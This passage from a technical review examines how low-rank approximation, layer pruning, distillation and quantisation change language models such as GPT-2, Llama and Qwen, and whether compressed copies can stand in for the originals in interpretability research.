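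*Dobi-SVD* (2025) also learns where to cut. It reports a perplexity of 9.07 for LLaMA 7B on Wikipedia at a 40 per cent "parameter-compression rate", and calls this 78.7 per cent better than the best earlier method, which would put that method at about 43. SVD-LLM scored about the same with 60 per cent of the weights removed, so the 40 per cent probably refers to the weights that remain, which would make this a large improvement.

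Choosing ranks well is still difficult. *Swift-SVD* (2026) reports that rules of thumb can do worse than giving every matrix the same rank, and *LACE-SVD* (2026) finds that keeping each layer's error small is not enough to preserve the whole model's behaviour, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (October 2026) still calls the choice of ranks the main bottleneck. In addition, most published scores measure perplexity or accuracy rather than the compressed model's agreement with the original.

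### Cutting a trained map or training a smaller one

Researchers can train a matrix under a rank limit from the start instead of reducing the rank of a trained one. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) compares the two approaches on a *lens*, a tool that shows what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through. A lens converts the activations at some layer into a form that the model's output step can use. Researchers train the lens to match the model's final predictions and leave the model unchanged.

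The translation is a matrix L that starts as the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. Training adds a correction:

L = I + cBA

Here c is a constant, and the thin matrices A and B limit the rank of the correction to r. In GPT-2 Small, a full correction needs 768 × 768 weights. At rank 64, A and B together need a sixth as many.

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a lens with no limit on rank, then cut its correction to rank 64. At the final layer, the KL divergence from the model's predictions rose by 54 per cent. When they trained a lens at rank 64 from the start, its divergence was within 7 per cent of that of the unlimited lens. Some of the increase after cutting may be due to ordinary SVD, which ignores the inputs. A method like SVD-LLM might have increased the divergence less.

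The unlimited correction was not close to low rank, since its 64 strongest pieces held only 59 per cent of its total squared size. Training at rank 64 had therefore found a different matrix that predicted about as well, rather than a truncated version of the same one. This is possible because the two lenses only have to match on activations that the model produces, and only in ways that affect the predicted tokens.

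Even then, the rank-64 lens chose the same top token as the unlimited one only 70.3 per cent of the time on average across the layers, though the figure was 88.8 per cent at the final layer.

These results concern a tool for reading a model, so they don't measure what happens to a compressed model. They illustrate a choice faced by anyone making a low-rank surrogate. Cutting preserves more of the original matrix but can damage behaviour, while training recovers the behaviour but may replace the matrix with a different one. Low-rank lenses are also useful in their own right, since the savings allowed Pettyjohn and colleagues to train 482 of them for a model with 70 billion weights.

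### When a lower rank improves the answers

Lowering the rank of a weight matrix sometimes makes a model more accurate. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) describes layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which lowers the rank of one matrix at a time and searches for the reduction that helps most. The researchers tested it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using facts such as a person's native language. The best reduction to a single layer raised accuracy from 13.3 to 24.1 per cent without retraining.

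Most of the gains came from reducing the rank of MLP matrices in later layers, sometimes by more than 90 per cent. Doing the same in early layers made performance worse. The questions that only the reduced model answered correctly were mostly about facts that appeared less often in the training data. The original model had usually answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of".

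To find out why, Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak pieces of the matrix. The model then produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that the strong and weak pieces favour different answers, and that mixing them gives a poor compromise. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a similar explanation, in which the MLPs store simple associations between words. For example, "the" is often a good guess after "in", and lowering the rank of the MLP's matrices weakens that guess enough for the model to give the answer in the context instead.

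The improvement is useful for engineering, but it makes the copy a doubtful substitute for GPT-J in interpretation. Questions that the model already got right stayed right as the rank was lowered further, so the rise in accuracy means that about 11 per cent of all the answers changed from wrong to right. Studying the copy cannot show why GPT-J gets these questions wrong, because the part responsible is missing. Perplexity barely reflected the change, rising from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

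Researchers can still learn about the original model by comparing it with the low-rank copy. If removing certain directions stops the model from answering "the", those directions probably helped cause that answer. Here, lowering the rank serves as an ablation.

### Attention heads are already low-rank

Each attention head in GPT-2 Small squeezes the 768 numbers at a position into 64. Leaving out some constant offsets and rescaling, the score that determines how much position i attends to position j is

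score = xᵢᵀ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼ

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Their product is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank cannot exceed 64, because everything has to pass through 64 numbers. The same limit applies to the product of the value and output matrices. Researchers can therefore describe either product with at most 64 pairs of directions, without removing anything from the model.

Compression usually acts on a layer's stacked matrices, which can have a rank of up to 768. Lowering the rank of the stacked query matrix forces the 12 heads to share a smaller set of read directions, which may make it harder to tell their roles apart.

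In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used SVD to split each head's attention score into 64 terms. They tested GPT-2 Small on 256 prompts like the one about Mary, John and the drink. For each score, they set aside the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, and treated the rest as the signal. For example, if the terms were 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −0.9, the last four would add up to −0.1, leaving 5 and 3. The signal typically had 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three.

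However, different inputs used different terms. A head may need only three directions for any one sentence but dozens across all the text it handles. Permanently cutting the head to rank 3 would break it, but a researcher can select the relevant directions separately for each sentence and leave the head intact.

### Whether the directions mean anything

Some of these directions seem to have recognisable roles. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds several in a single head, including one that separates meanings and another that tracks which people or things in a sentence are important. A whole head might therefore be too large a unit of explanation.

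*Traveling Words* (2023) looked for directions in the value-output products that resemble the model's encodings of particular words. It found recognisable themes, such as gender, in 9 of the 12 heads in layer 11, but only one interpretable head in layer 5, with themes of politics and chemistry, and none in layer 0. Directions in early layers may still mean something, since a comparison with single words would miss anything more abstract.

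*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) used a language model to describe the three strongest directions for every head in Llama 3.2 1B, and tested whether the descriptions predicted which texts would activate those directions. It reports that people can understand the directions. But a surrogate would keep many more than these three, which are the most likely to be understandable.

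SVD directions also call for caution for mathematical reasons. They must be at right angles to each other, but features in superposition overlap. If a matrix responds to two overlapping features, SVD may return one direction for what they share and another for how they differ. When two pieces have equal strength, their directions are partly arbitrary, because rotating the two input directions and the two output directions together gives an equally valid decomposition.

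### Bilinear MLPs

An ordinary MLP is harder to split into directions because of the non-linear function between its two matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a design without it. Each neuron takes two readings of the input and multiplies them:

activation = (w · x)(v · x)

Because this only multiplies pairs of inputs, a single matrix Q can record everything that contributes to a chosen output direction. The output along that direction is

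xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

The eᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q, which are orthogonal, and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. The formula is exact and becomes an approximation only when researchers drop the terms with small eigenvalues.

They applied this to a small transformer trained on simple children's stories, using SAEs to choose the input and output features. One output feature makes positive words such as "good" more likely after "not" when the preceding features favour negative words such as "bad". It has two unusually large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. As a simplified illustration, let s be the strength of the negative sentiment and n the strength of the negation, and suppose the two eigenvectors correspond to their sum and their difference:

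output ≈ 0.62 (s + n)²/2 − 0.66 (s − n)²/2

If one of s and n is 1 and the other is 0, the terms almost cancel and the output is −0.02. If both are 1, the output is 1.24. These two terms are therefore enough to show that the feature responds to negative sentiment and negation together but to neither alone.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. The two terms also describe the feature only roughly. Their prediction had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. A broader test covered three language models with up to 16 layers. For most output features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75, counting only text on which the feature was active. This measure excludes errors where the approximation is active but the real feature is not.

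Another test had a known answer. Someone had trained a network to classify images by whether they resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, and had challenged researchers to discover the rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. It had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the hidden image.

In networks that recognise digits, keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. When random noise was added to the training images, the networks had fewer large eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors looked more like pen strokes. Here lower rank did go with better readability, although the researchers judged this by eye.

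An eigenvector does not necessarily represent a single concept. Pearce and colleagues warn that when many eigenvalues are large, the eigenvectors may be hard to interpret because they must be at right angles to each other. In deep networks, the method also needs an SAE to provide meaningful output directions. Most leading models use MLPs that keep the non-linear function, so researchers cannot simply extract a bilinear network from an existing model. A newly trained bilinear network performs almost as well, but its mechanisms could differ from the original's.

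### Splitting matrices into tensors

*Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orus, 2025) argues that tensorisation could make neural networks both smaller and easier to study. The technique rearranges a weight matrix into an array with more than two dimensions, called a tensor, and splits it into a chain of smaller tensors. Neighbouring tensors share an index, and the number of values this index can take, called the bond dimension, limits how much information can pass between them.

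For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights. Hamreras and colleagues treat its inputs and outputs as 10 × 10 × 10 blocks and use three tensors with a bond dimension of 20:

10 × 10 × 20 + 20 × 10 × 10 × 20 + 20 × 10 × 10 = 44,000

This is 95.6 per cent fewer weights. A matrix with a small bond dimension can still have a high rank. For example, the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has the highest possible rank, but it splits into three 10 × 10 identity matrices with a bond dimension of 1.

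The argument for using tensorisation in interpretation is that a tensorised layer is equivalent to several sparse layers in a row. The numbers passed along the chain, called *bond features*, give researchers intermediate steps to examine, which an ordinary layer doesn't have. Singh and Orus work at Multiverse Computing, which sells compressed AI models, but the paper also reports a comparison unfavourable to tensorisation.

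All its experiments use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify well. One tensorised network had 19,002 weights and scored 97.79 per cent, while the ordinary network had 63,050 weights and scored 98.22 per cent. To test whether bond features were meaningful, the researchers found the 100 images that activated each feature most and the 100 that activated it least. They then measured the share of images in the more uniform group that showed that group's most common digit.

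The average was 83 per cent for the bond features and 93 per cent for an ordinary layer of the same width. In another test, nearly all the bond features responded to several digits unless the researchers counted only extreme activations, and the results for the ordinary layer were similar. Hamreras and colleagues accept that bond features are not inherently more selective, and now base their argument on the extra steps that tensorisation exposes.

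Those steps are not unique, because researchers can insert a matrix and its inverse between two tensors in the chain, which changes the bond features but not the layer's output. Hamreras and colleagues think this provides complementary views of the network. But it also means that a bond feature may reflect the choice of decomposition rather than how the original network works. Their experiments cannot show whether this happens, because they trained the tensorised networks from scratch instead of making them from existing ones.

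## Removing layers

Removing whole layers reduces the number of steps between a network's input and its prediction, whereas lowering the rank of a matrix leaves that number unchanged. Each removal is a large cut, since a single layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads, 3,072 neurons and about 7 million weights.

### Why a network survives the loss of a layer

A network can lose a layer because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the next one still receives most of its usual input. In a network where each layer replaced its input, the next layer would receive something quite unlike anything it saw in training. If h is the stream that enters a network of two layers, and f₁ and f₂ are the functions they compute, the output is

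h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

Deleting the first layer leaves h + f₂(h). The second layer still works, although its input has changed.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, which predates transformers, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) described a residual network as a collection of paths, since information can pass through each layer or skip it. When they removed layers from trained networks, they found that the paths did not depend strongly on one another. In a 110-layer network, most of the training signal came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

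Describing the network in terms of paths is an approximation. A layer's response to a sum of inputs generally differs from the sum of its responses to each input, so deleting one layer also changes what the later layers do.

### Fewer paths to trace

A residual network with n layers has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one layer halves that number, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) points out. Twelve layers give 4,096 paths, and six give 64. Medium-length paths are the most common. In a 12-layer network, 924 paths pass through exactly six layers, and only one passes through all 12.

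These figures treat a layer as a single step, but information in a transformer can skip the attention step or the MLP separately. Someone tracing a circuit also has to know which of the 12 heads the information went through. That gives 13 options at each attention step (including skipping it) and 2 at each MLP, or 26 per layer.

| What counts as a step | Paths with 12 layers | Paths with 6 layers |
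|---|---:|---:|
| A whole layer | 4,096 | 64 |
| An attention step or an MLP | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| A single head or an MLP | 95 million billion | 309 million |

Halving the depth reduces the number of paths through the network to its square root. The practical saving is smaller, because nobody traces every path and most paths matter little for any one behaviour. For a search such as ACDC, the number of connections to test falls only to about a quarter. Shorter paths should still be easier to follow, unless the remaining layers combine several steps that the original network performed one after another.

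### Computations that need several layers

Some algorithms need a minimum number of steps. The standard example is the induction head, the second-layer head in the circuit that continues a repeated sequence. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) illustrates the task with the text "baebcabebdea". The last letter is "a", and the previous "a" was followed by "b", so the network should predict "b".

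*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers can do this with one head each and no MLPs. The first layer records each previous letter, and the second layer uses that record to find the match.

With only one layer, the final position can find the earlier "a", but the "a" position has no information about what came next. The "b" position contains the answer, but nothing marks it as following an "a". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the one-layer transformer's size would have to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

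The proof relies on communication complexity, the study of how much information people have to exchange to solve a problem together. In a rough version of the argument, Ann has a list of 1,000 bits, and Ben wants to know one of them. They write a text together, with Ann's bits in every second position. Ben puts an "a" just before the bit he wants, another "a" at the end of the text, and filler in his remaining positions. A network that solves the task will output Ben's bit.

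In a one-layer network, the last position's query depends only on the last letter, so Ann can add up her bits' contribution to the attention step without knowing where Ben put his first "a". She sends him the totals, and he adds his own letters' share and gets the answer. He could have recovered any of the 1,000 bits from the same message, so it has to hold at least 1,000 bits. The number of heads, their dimensions and the precision of the arithmetic limit how much the totals can hold, so at least one of these has to grow with the length of the text.

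*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough even if the network has to match the last several tokens instead of one. Chained lookups can need more layers. In a two-step version of the task, the network first finds the "b" that followed the earlier "a". It then goes back to the "b" before that one, which was followed by "c", and predicts "c". The number of lookups can roughly double with each layer, because once the network has found where one lookup leads from each position, the next layer can join two lookups together.

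A six-layer copy has enough depth for an induction head, but removing layers from a trained network can still break one. If a single layer contains all the heads that record the previous token, deleting that layer disables every induction head that relies on them. GPT-2 Small is less vulnerable to this because its circuit for the Mary and John prompts includes previous-token heads in three layers.

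### Scoring layers

The usual way to choose layers for removal is to look for those that change the residual stream least. Engineers run the network on some sample text and calculate, for each layer,

score = 1 − cosine similarity of the layer's input and output

averaged over the tokens. A method called ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest scores. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and enters a layer as (10, 0).

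| The layer adds | Output | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| (10, 0) | (20, 0) | 1.000 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (10, 1) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 0.707 | 0.293 |

A layer that adds (0, 1) can matter even though it looks almost useless by this measure. A later layer may use only the second number, perhaps to determine whether to close a bracket, and the small addition is then the only signal it gets.

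*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) warns that layers can have highly similar activations without performing the same function. It also reports that the pattern of similarity depends on the model family. In Llama 3.1 8B, similarity is concentrated among nearby layers, whereas in Qwen's models it extends across most of the network.

Their results suggest that similarity is a poor way to choose which layers to remove. When they removed 7 of Llama's 32 layers using ShortGPT's score, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 6.2 to 63.4. With their own method, which groups similar layers and spreads the removals across the groups, it rose to 27.9. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the same number of layers from the same model, but chose them by measuring how much each deletion damaged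 its predictions. This gave a perplexity between 13.1 and 14.7, depending on the search method.

### Losing arithmetic but keeping summaries

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They tested each copy on school mathematics problems, programming tasks and summaries of news articles. Removing certain layers caused sharp drops in the mathematics and programming scores. These layers differed between models, and a few other layers made little difference to any of the tasks. Summarisation held up well unless the copy could no longer write coherent text.

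The pruned copies made elementary mistakes. One was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, then also multiplied 364 by 7 incorrectly.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the copies had lost arithmetic or only the ability to write out long solutions. They gave the copies 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy. On the programming tasks, Qwen made many more errors in matching brackets when layer 23 was removed.

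Researchers had often blamed such failures on repetitive text, but Shrestha and colleagues found that repetition only partly explained them. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text was mostly still fluent. Mistral without layer 24 kept generating unneeded text after giving its answers, yet its scores did not fall.

These tests could help someone decide where in the original model to look for arithmetic. They can't show that a particular layer does the arithmetic, because it may only supply something that later layers need. They also show that a copy's success on one task is no evidence that it can replace the original on another.

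Retraining repaired only some of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the models' layers, then trained the shortened copies on the original models' solutions to mathematics problems like those in the test. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the original, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent. They do not claim that full recovery is impossible, because their main experiments used a single graphics processor and modest amounts of data.

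### Which layers look redundant

Calling a layer redundant suggests that it contributes little to the network in general. Kim and colleagues tested whether the same layers look redundant under different criteria. They used seven search methods to remove 7 or 9 layers from three models with 8 billion weights. In one version, they chose layers to keep perplexity low on web text. In the other, they chose layers to keep the scores of right answers to common-sense questions well above those of wrong answers.

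The first criterion mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the network, while the second removed layers that were more spread out. The table shows the results of removing 9 layers from Qwen3 8B with the simplest search, which tests each layer once and removes the ones whose absence does the least damage. Perplexity is averaged over three collections of text, and accuracy over six common-sense and reading tests.

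| How the layers were chosen | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, nothing removed | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Perplexity on web text | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Answers to common-sense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The two copies score about the same on the accuracy tests, but one of them can barely predict ordinary text. Someone who compared only accuracy might have chosen that one as a surrogate.

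Kim and colleagues changed the sample data and the measure of success together, so they cannot tell which mattered more, and they ran each search only once. The choice of criterion changed average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, less than the choice of search method, which changed it by up to 7.5 points.

### Repair changes the best choice

Testing every possible set of layers usually takes too long. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang et al., 2026) made the search manageable by mostly treating layers in pairs and limiting how many were removed. It evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, each with and without a repair.

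The repair replaces each run of consecutive missing layers with one matrix, T. The MLP just before the gap then adds mT to the residual stream, where m is its normal output. Su and colleagues choose T so that the stream after the gap is as close as possible to the original model's on some sample text. They can usually merge T into the MLP's output matrix, so the repaired copy has no extra weights.

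To see how removals combine, they compared the loss from removing two groups of layers together with the loss from removing each alone:

interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing the first − cost of removing the second

Apart from a few critical groups, mostly at the start of the network, neighbouring groups had a positive interaction, meaning that removing both did more damage than the two separate removals added together. This effect faded as the groups got further apart, over a distance of about three to six layers. Without repair, the best choice was therefore to spread the removals out. When at least four pairs had to be removed, taking them out as a single block, even the best one, left perplexity 18 to 588 per cent above the best possible result.

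With the repair, the best layers to remove formed one continuous block, or one block and a short run elsewhere. A single matrix can imitate the combined effect of neighbouring layers, so the interaction between them does less harm. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles for the largest removals that Su and colleagues searched exhaustively.

| Model | Layers removed | Original | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Best set with repair |
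|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

In Qwen3 14B, the set of removed layers that gave the best results without repair gave worse results with it. Each repair matrix is fitted on the assumption that the rest of the network is intact, which is false when there are several gaps.

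A layer's absence from the best copy is therefore weak evidence of what the layer did in the original. The layer may be missing because a matrix could approximate the combined effect of it and its neighbours. The repaired MLP is also misleading, because its output now includes an approximation of what several other layers did. A researcher who used the copy to explain the MLP's neurons would wrongly attribute some of those layers' effects to them.

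Su and colleagues also propose a better score than cosine similarity. For a block of layers, it is

score = Σ (g · δ)²

where δ is the error that remains in the stream after the repair, g measures how strongly the model's loss responds to a change there, and the sum runs over the tokens. In the example with two numbers, a small error in the second number would count heavily if later layers relied on it. The block with the lowest score was within 5 per cent of the best for 19 of the 22 block lengths they tested. Cosine similarity managed this for only 2.

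Like Kim and colleagues, they found that which layers to remove depends on the goal. When a search removed 8 of Llama's layers while trying to preserve its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, its MMLU score fell from 68.4 to 27.0 per cent, close to guessing. When the search used MMLU questions instead, the pruned model scored 67.6 per cent. On Wikipedia articles, though, the pruned models chosen for MMLU had 1.7 to 4.9 times the perplexity of those chosen for Wikipedia text.

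### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

DistilGPT2 is a distilled copy of GPT-2 Small with 6 layers instead of 12. Its developers kept the width of the residual stream, initialized the 6 layers with every other layer of GPT-2 Small, and trained the copy partly to match the original's output probabilities. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the two networks on two tasks for which earlier researchers had mapped GPT-2's circuits.

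Faumi and Sumanathilaka used 1,000 prompts for each of two tasks. One was the names task, with prompts like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The other was the year-completion task that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC.

To trace the circuits, they first calculated how much each part of a network directly added to the score of the right answer, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. They also ran the network on altered prompts, restored one head's activations from the normal prompt, and measured how much of the normal answer came back. Finally, they looked for heads in the student whose attention patterns resembled those of important heads in the teacher, using half the prompts to find matches and the other half to check them.

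| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity on children's stories | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 33.0 | 49.3 |
| Names: right name preferred | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Names: score of right name minus wrong name | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Names: largest contribution from any layer | 2.74 | 0.017 |
| Years: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Years: total probability of later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

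#### The names circuit

The student did worse than guessing on the names task. It tended to prefer the person mentioned twice, who is the wrong answer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest it may favour names it has seen often, but they didn't test this.

In GPT-2, layer 9, which contains some of the name movers, contributed the most to the right answer. No layer in the student contributed even a hundredth as much. Some of the student's heads had attention patterns similar to those of name movers, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none of these heads clearly reproduced a name mover's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

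The student's poor accuracy is convincing evidence that the original mechanism no longer works properly, but the evidence about individual heads is weaker. Faumi and Sumanathilaka restored activations in seven heads that had the same layer and head numbers as parts of GPT-2's circuit. However, the student began with every other layer of the teacher, so its layer 4 did not come from the teacher's layer 4. Most of the seven heads therefore probably did not correspond to the intended heads in the teacher.

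#### The years circuit

The student did much better with years. In GPT-2, the strongest direct contributions come from head 1 in layer 9 and from the MLPs in layers 9 and 10. In the student, they come from head 1 in layer 4 and the MLPs in layers 4 and 5. The two heads have very similar attention patterns, with an average correlation of 0.945, and both attend to the last two digits of the starting year.

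Two heads in the first two layers also mattered about as much in both networks. Restoring one recovered 61 per cent of the effect in GPT-2 and 52 per cent in the student, and restoring the other recovered 56 and 47 per cent.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively moving the mechanism into an earlier layer. A simpler explanation may be that the student inherited the head instead of rebuilding it. The student started with copies of half the teacher's layers, possibly including layer 9, and both attention heads are number 1 in their layer.

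The attention patterns also leave open whether the heads do the same thing. On one prompt, GPT-2's head gave 8.5 per cent of its attention to the crucial digits, while the student's gave 23.3 per cent. On the names task, a correlation of 0.78 had not meant that a head did the same job. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they did not trace the whole route from the early heads through the comparison to the answer, so they have shown that the student kept the ability and a similar head, but not that it kept the complete circuit.

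#### Why one survived and the other did not

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's depth. This is plausible, but a hard limit on depth cannot explain why the names circuit did not survive. The student has six layers, and the circuit's longest chain has about four attention steps: a previous-token head and an induction head to detect the repeated name, a head to suppress attention to it, and a name mover. Training may not have rewarded the names task enough to preserve the circuit, or deleting half the layers may have damaged it too badly to recover. Two circuits in one pair of networks are too few to tell.

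The earlier comparison in *Distilled Circuits* found less dramatic differences. Its main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. GPT-2 rated the right number about 450 times as likely as a wrong one, and DistilGPT2 about 40 times. When the researchers removed the circuit they had identified, each network slightly preferred the wrong number. The student relied more heavily on fewer parts and had lost the function of a GPT-2 head that attends to earlier numbers in the sequence. The paper reports similar patterns of transfer on the names task, which is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse. Faumi and Sumanathilaka concede that the student might do part of the task in another way that their methods missed.

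#### What the student would have taught about GPT-2

A researcher who studied only DistilGPT2 would have been wrong about how GPT-2 handles names. They would have concluded that GPT-2 usually picks the person mentioned twice, and perhaps explained this as a preference for frequent names. They would have found no working name movers, although these are among the best-studied heads in GPT-2. They would also have missed the head that attends to earlier numbers in number sequences.

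On the years task, they could have predicted that GPT-2 has a head that attends to the last two digits of the starting year, followed by MLPs that favour later years. But if they had assumed that layer numbers carry over, they would have looked for that head in layer 4, when it is in layer 9. They might also have overestimated how strongly it attends to the digits.

The student's perplexity was about 50 per cent higher than GPT-2's on both collections of text, which did not show that the student had kept one ability and lost the other. Running GPT-2 itself on a few dozen prompts about names would have revealed the disagreement. To check the account of the years task, the researcher would have had to find the corresponding head in GPT-2 and switch it off.

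## Which method preserves behaviour best at a given size?

Down to about 4 bits per weight, quantisation preserves behaviour better than other ways of making a network equally small. The evidence comes from a few studies that tried several methods on the same models. Their results mostly favour quantisation, but differ more on which method comes second. Perplexities from separate experiments can't establish the ranking, because the models, texts and amounts of repair differ.

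### What makes a comparison fair

The copies should take up the same number of bits. Laborde, Cousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs*, put pruning and quantisation on one scale:

compression = 1 − (q/16) × (1 − s)

Here q is the number of bits per weight, s is the share of weights set to zero, and the original uses 16 bits. Removing half the weights gives 50 per cent, and so does storing them all at 8 bits. The formula slightly understates the size of a pruned model because it omits the record of where the zeros are, which can take one extra bit for every weight in the original.

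The copies also need the same amount of retraining after compression, since one retrained for days will usually beat one that wasn't retrained. They should take the same tests, which should measure agreement with the original as well as accuracy. None of the studies below compares quantised and pruned copies by how often they give the original's answers. Most of the evidence is therefore about scores, which can stay the same even when many answers change.

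### Seven methods on the same models

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tests seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Wanda and SparseGPT remove half of each model's weights. Among the quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ round weights to 4 bits, while SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits.

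The other copies were distilled students that started from the original model's weights. NVIDIA made two from Llama under the name Minitron, one with half the layers and one with narrower layers. Low-Rank Clone, which von Rad and colleagues tested on Qwen, has 43 per cent fewer weights than its teacher.

For each ability, they calculated

score = 100 × average of (copy's accuracy / original's accuracy)

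The knowledge score averages five English multiple-choice tests. The multilingual score gives equal weight to MMLU questions in 14 languages and a test of social bias. The reasoning score covers school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Copy of Llama 3.1 8B | Size on disk | Knowledge | Multilingual and bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
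|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5.4 GB | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.4 GB | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 8.5 GB | 97.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| Minitron, narrower | 8.5 GB | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
| Minitron, half the layers | 8.5 GB | 92.3 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 15.0 GB | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 15.0 GB | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |

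The pruned copies are as large as the original because the software still stored every zero. A compact format would shrink them to about 9 GB, close to the size of SmoothQuant and the two Minitron copies. At that size, SmoothQuant has the highest score in every column. The 4-bit copies are much smaller and mostly score even higher.

Quantisation achieved this lead with far less computation. The Minitron copies trained on nearly 200 billion tokens, which von Rad and colleagues estimate took five or six days on about 256 processors. GPTQ took ten minutes on Llama, and Wanda took 41 seconds.

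Even so, the quantised copies of Llama were noticeably worse at hard problems. GPTQ left its English MMLU score almost unchanged, at 61.4 per cent, but lowered its score on competition mathematics from 30.2 to 19.8 per cent and on MMLU in other languages from 56.0 to 49.3 per cent. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors build up over a long chain of reasoning. The three quantised copies of Qwen kept 95 to 99 per cent of its reasoning score, so the loss depends a good deal on the model.

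These scores make badly damaged copies look better than they are. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would get 25 per cent right, which counts as keeping 41 per cent of Llama's ability. Wanda's reasoning score of 40.2 averages 25 for each kind of mathematics and 70 for the science questions, where the copy did no better than guessing.

Guessing on MMLU also exaggerates how much better compression preserves knowledge than reasoning. Before correcting for guessing, Wanda kept 66 per cent of Llama's accuracy on MMLU and 25 per cent on school mathematics. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing earns on MMLU from both the original and compressed models' scores reduces the first figure to 43 per cent. For the Minitron copy with half the layers, the contrast remains after the correction, at 99 per cent for MMLU and 39 per cent for school mathematics.

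### Narrower or shallower

The two Minitron copies are unusually easy to compare fairly because they are the same size and went through the same kind of distillation. On school mathematics, the original scored 76.8 per cent, the narrower copy 51.6 and the shallower copy 30.0. The narrower copy also kept more knowledge overall, although the shallower one did better on MMLU. Their multilingual and instruction scores were too close to show which was better.

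Losing layers therefore seems to harm calculation more than losing width does. This would make sense if calculation needs several steps in a row, but the comparison covers only one pair of copies, which may differ in other ways, so we can't conclude that depth is the cause.

Von Rad and colleagues tried to find out in another experiment by pruning weights from only the first half of the layers, only the second half, only the attention heads or only the MLPs. Reasoning collapsed every time, and they concluded that the number of layers removed matters more than which layers are removed. But they only zeroed scattered weights and didn't remove any layers. The results are also hard to believe, because copies missing less than a tenth of their weights kept only 10 to 21 per cent of their reasoning score, while copies missing half their weights had kept at least 40 per cent.

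### What the sample text changes

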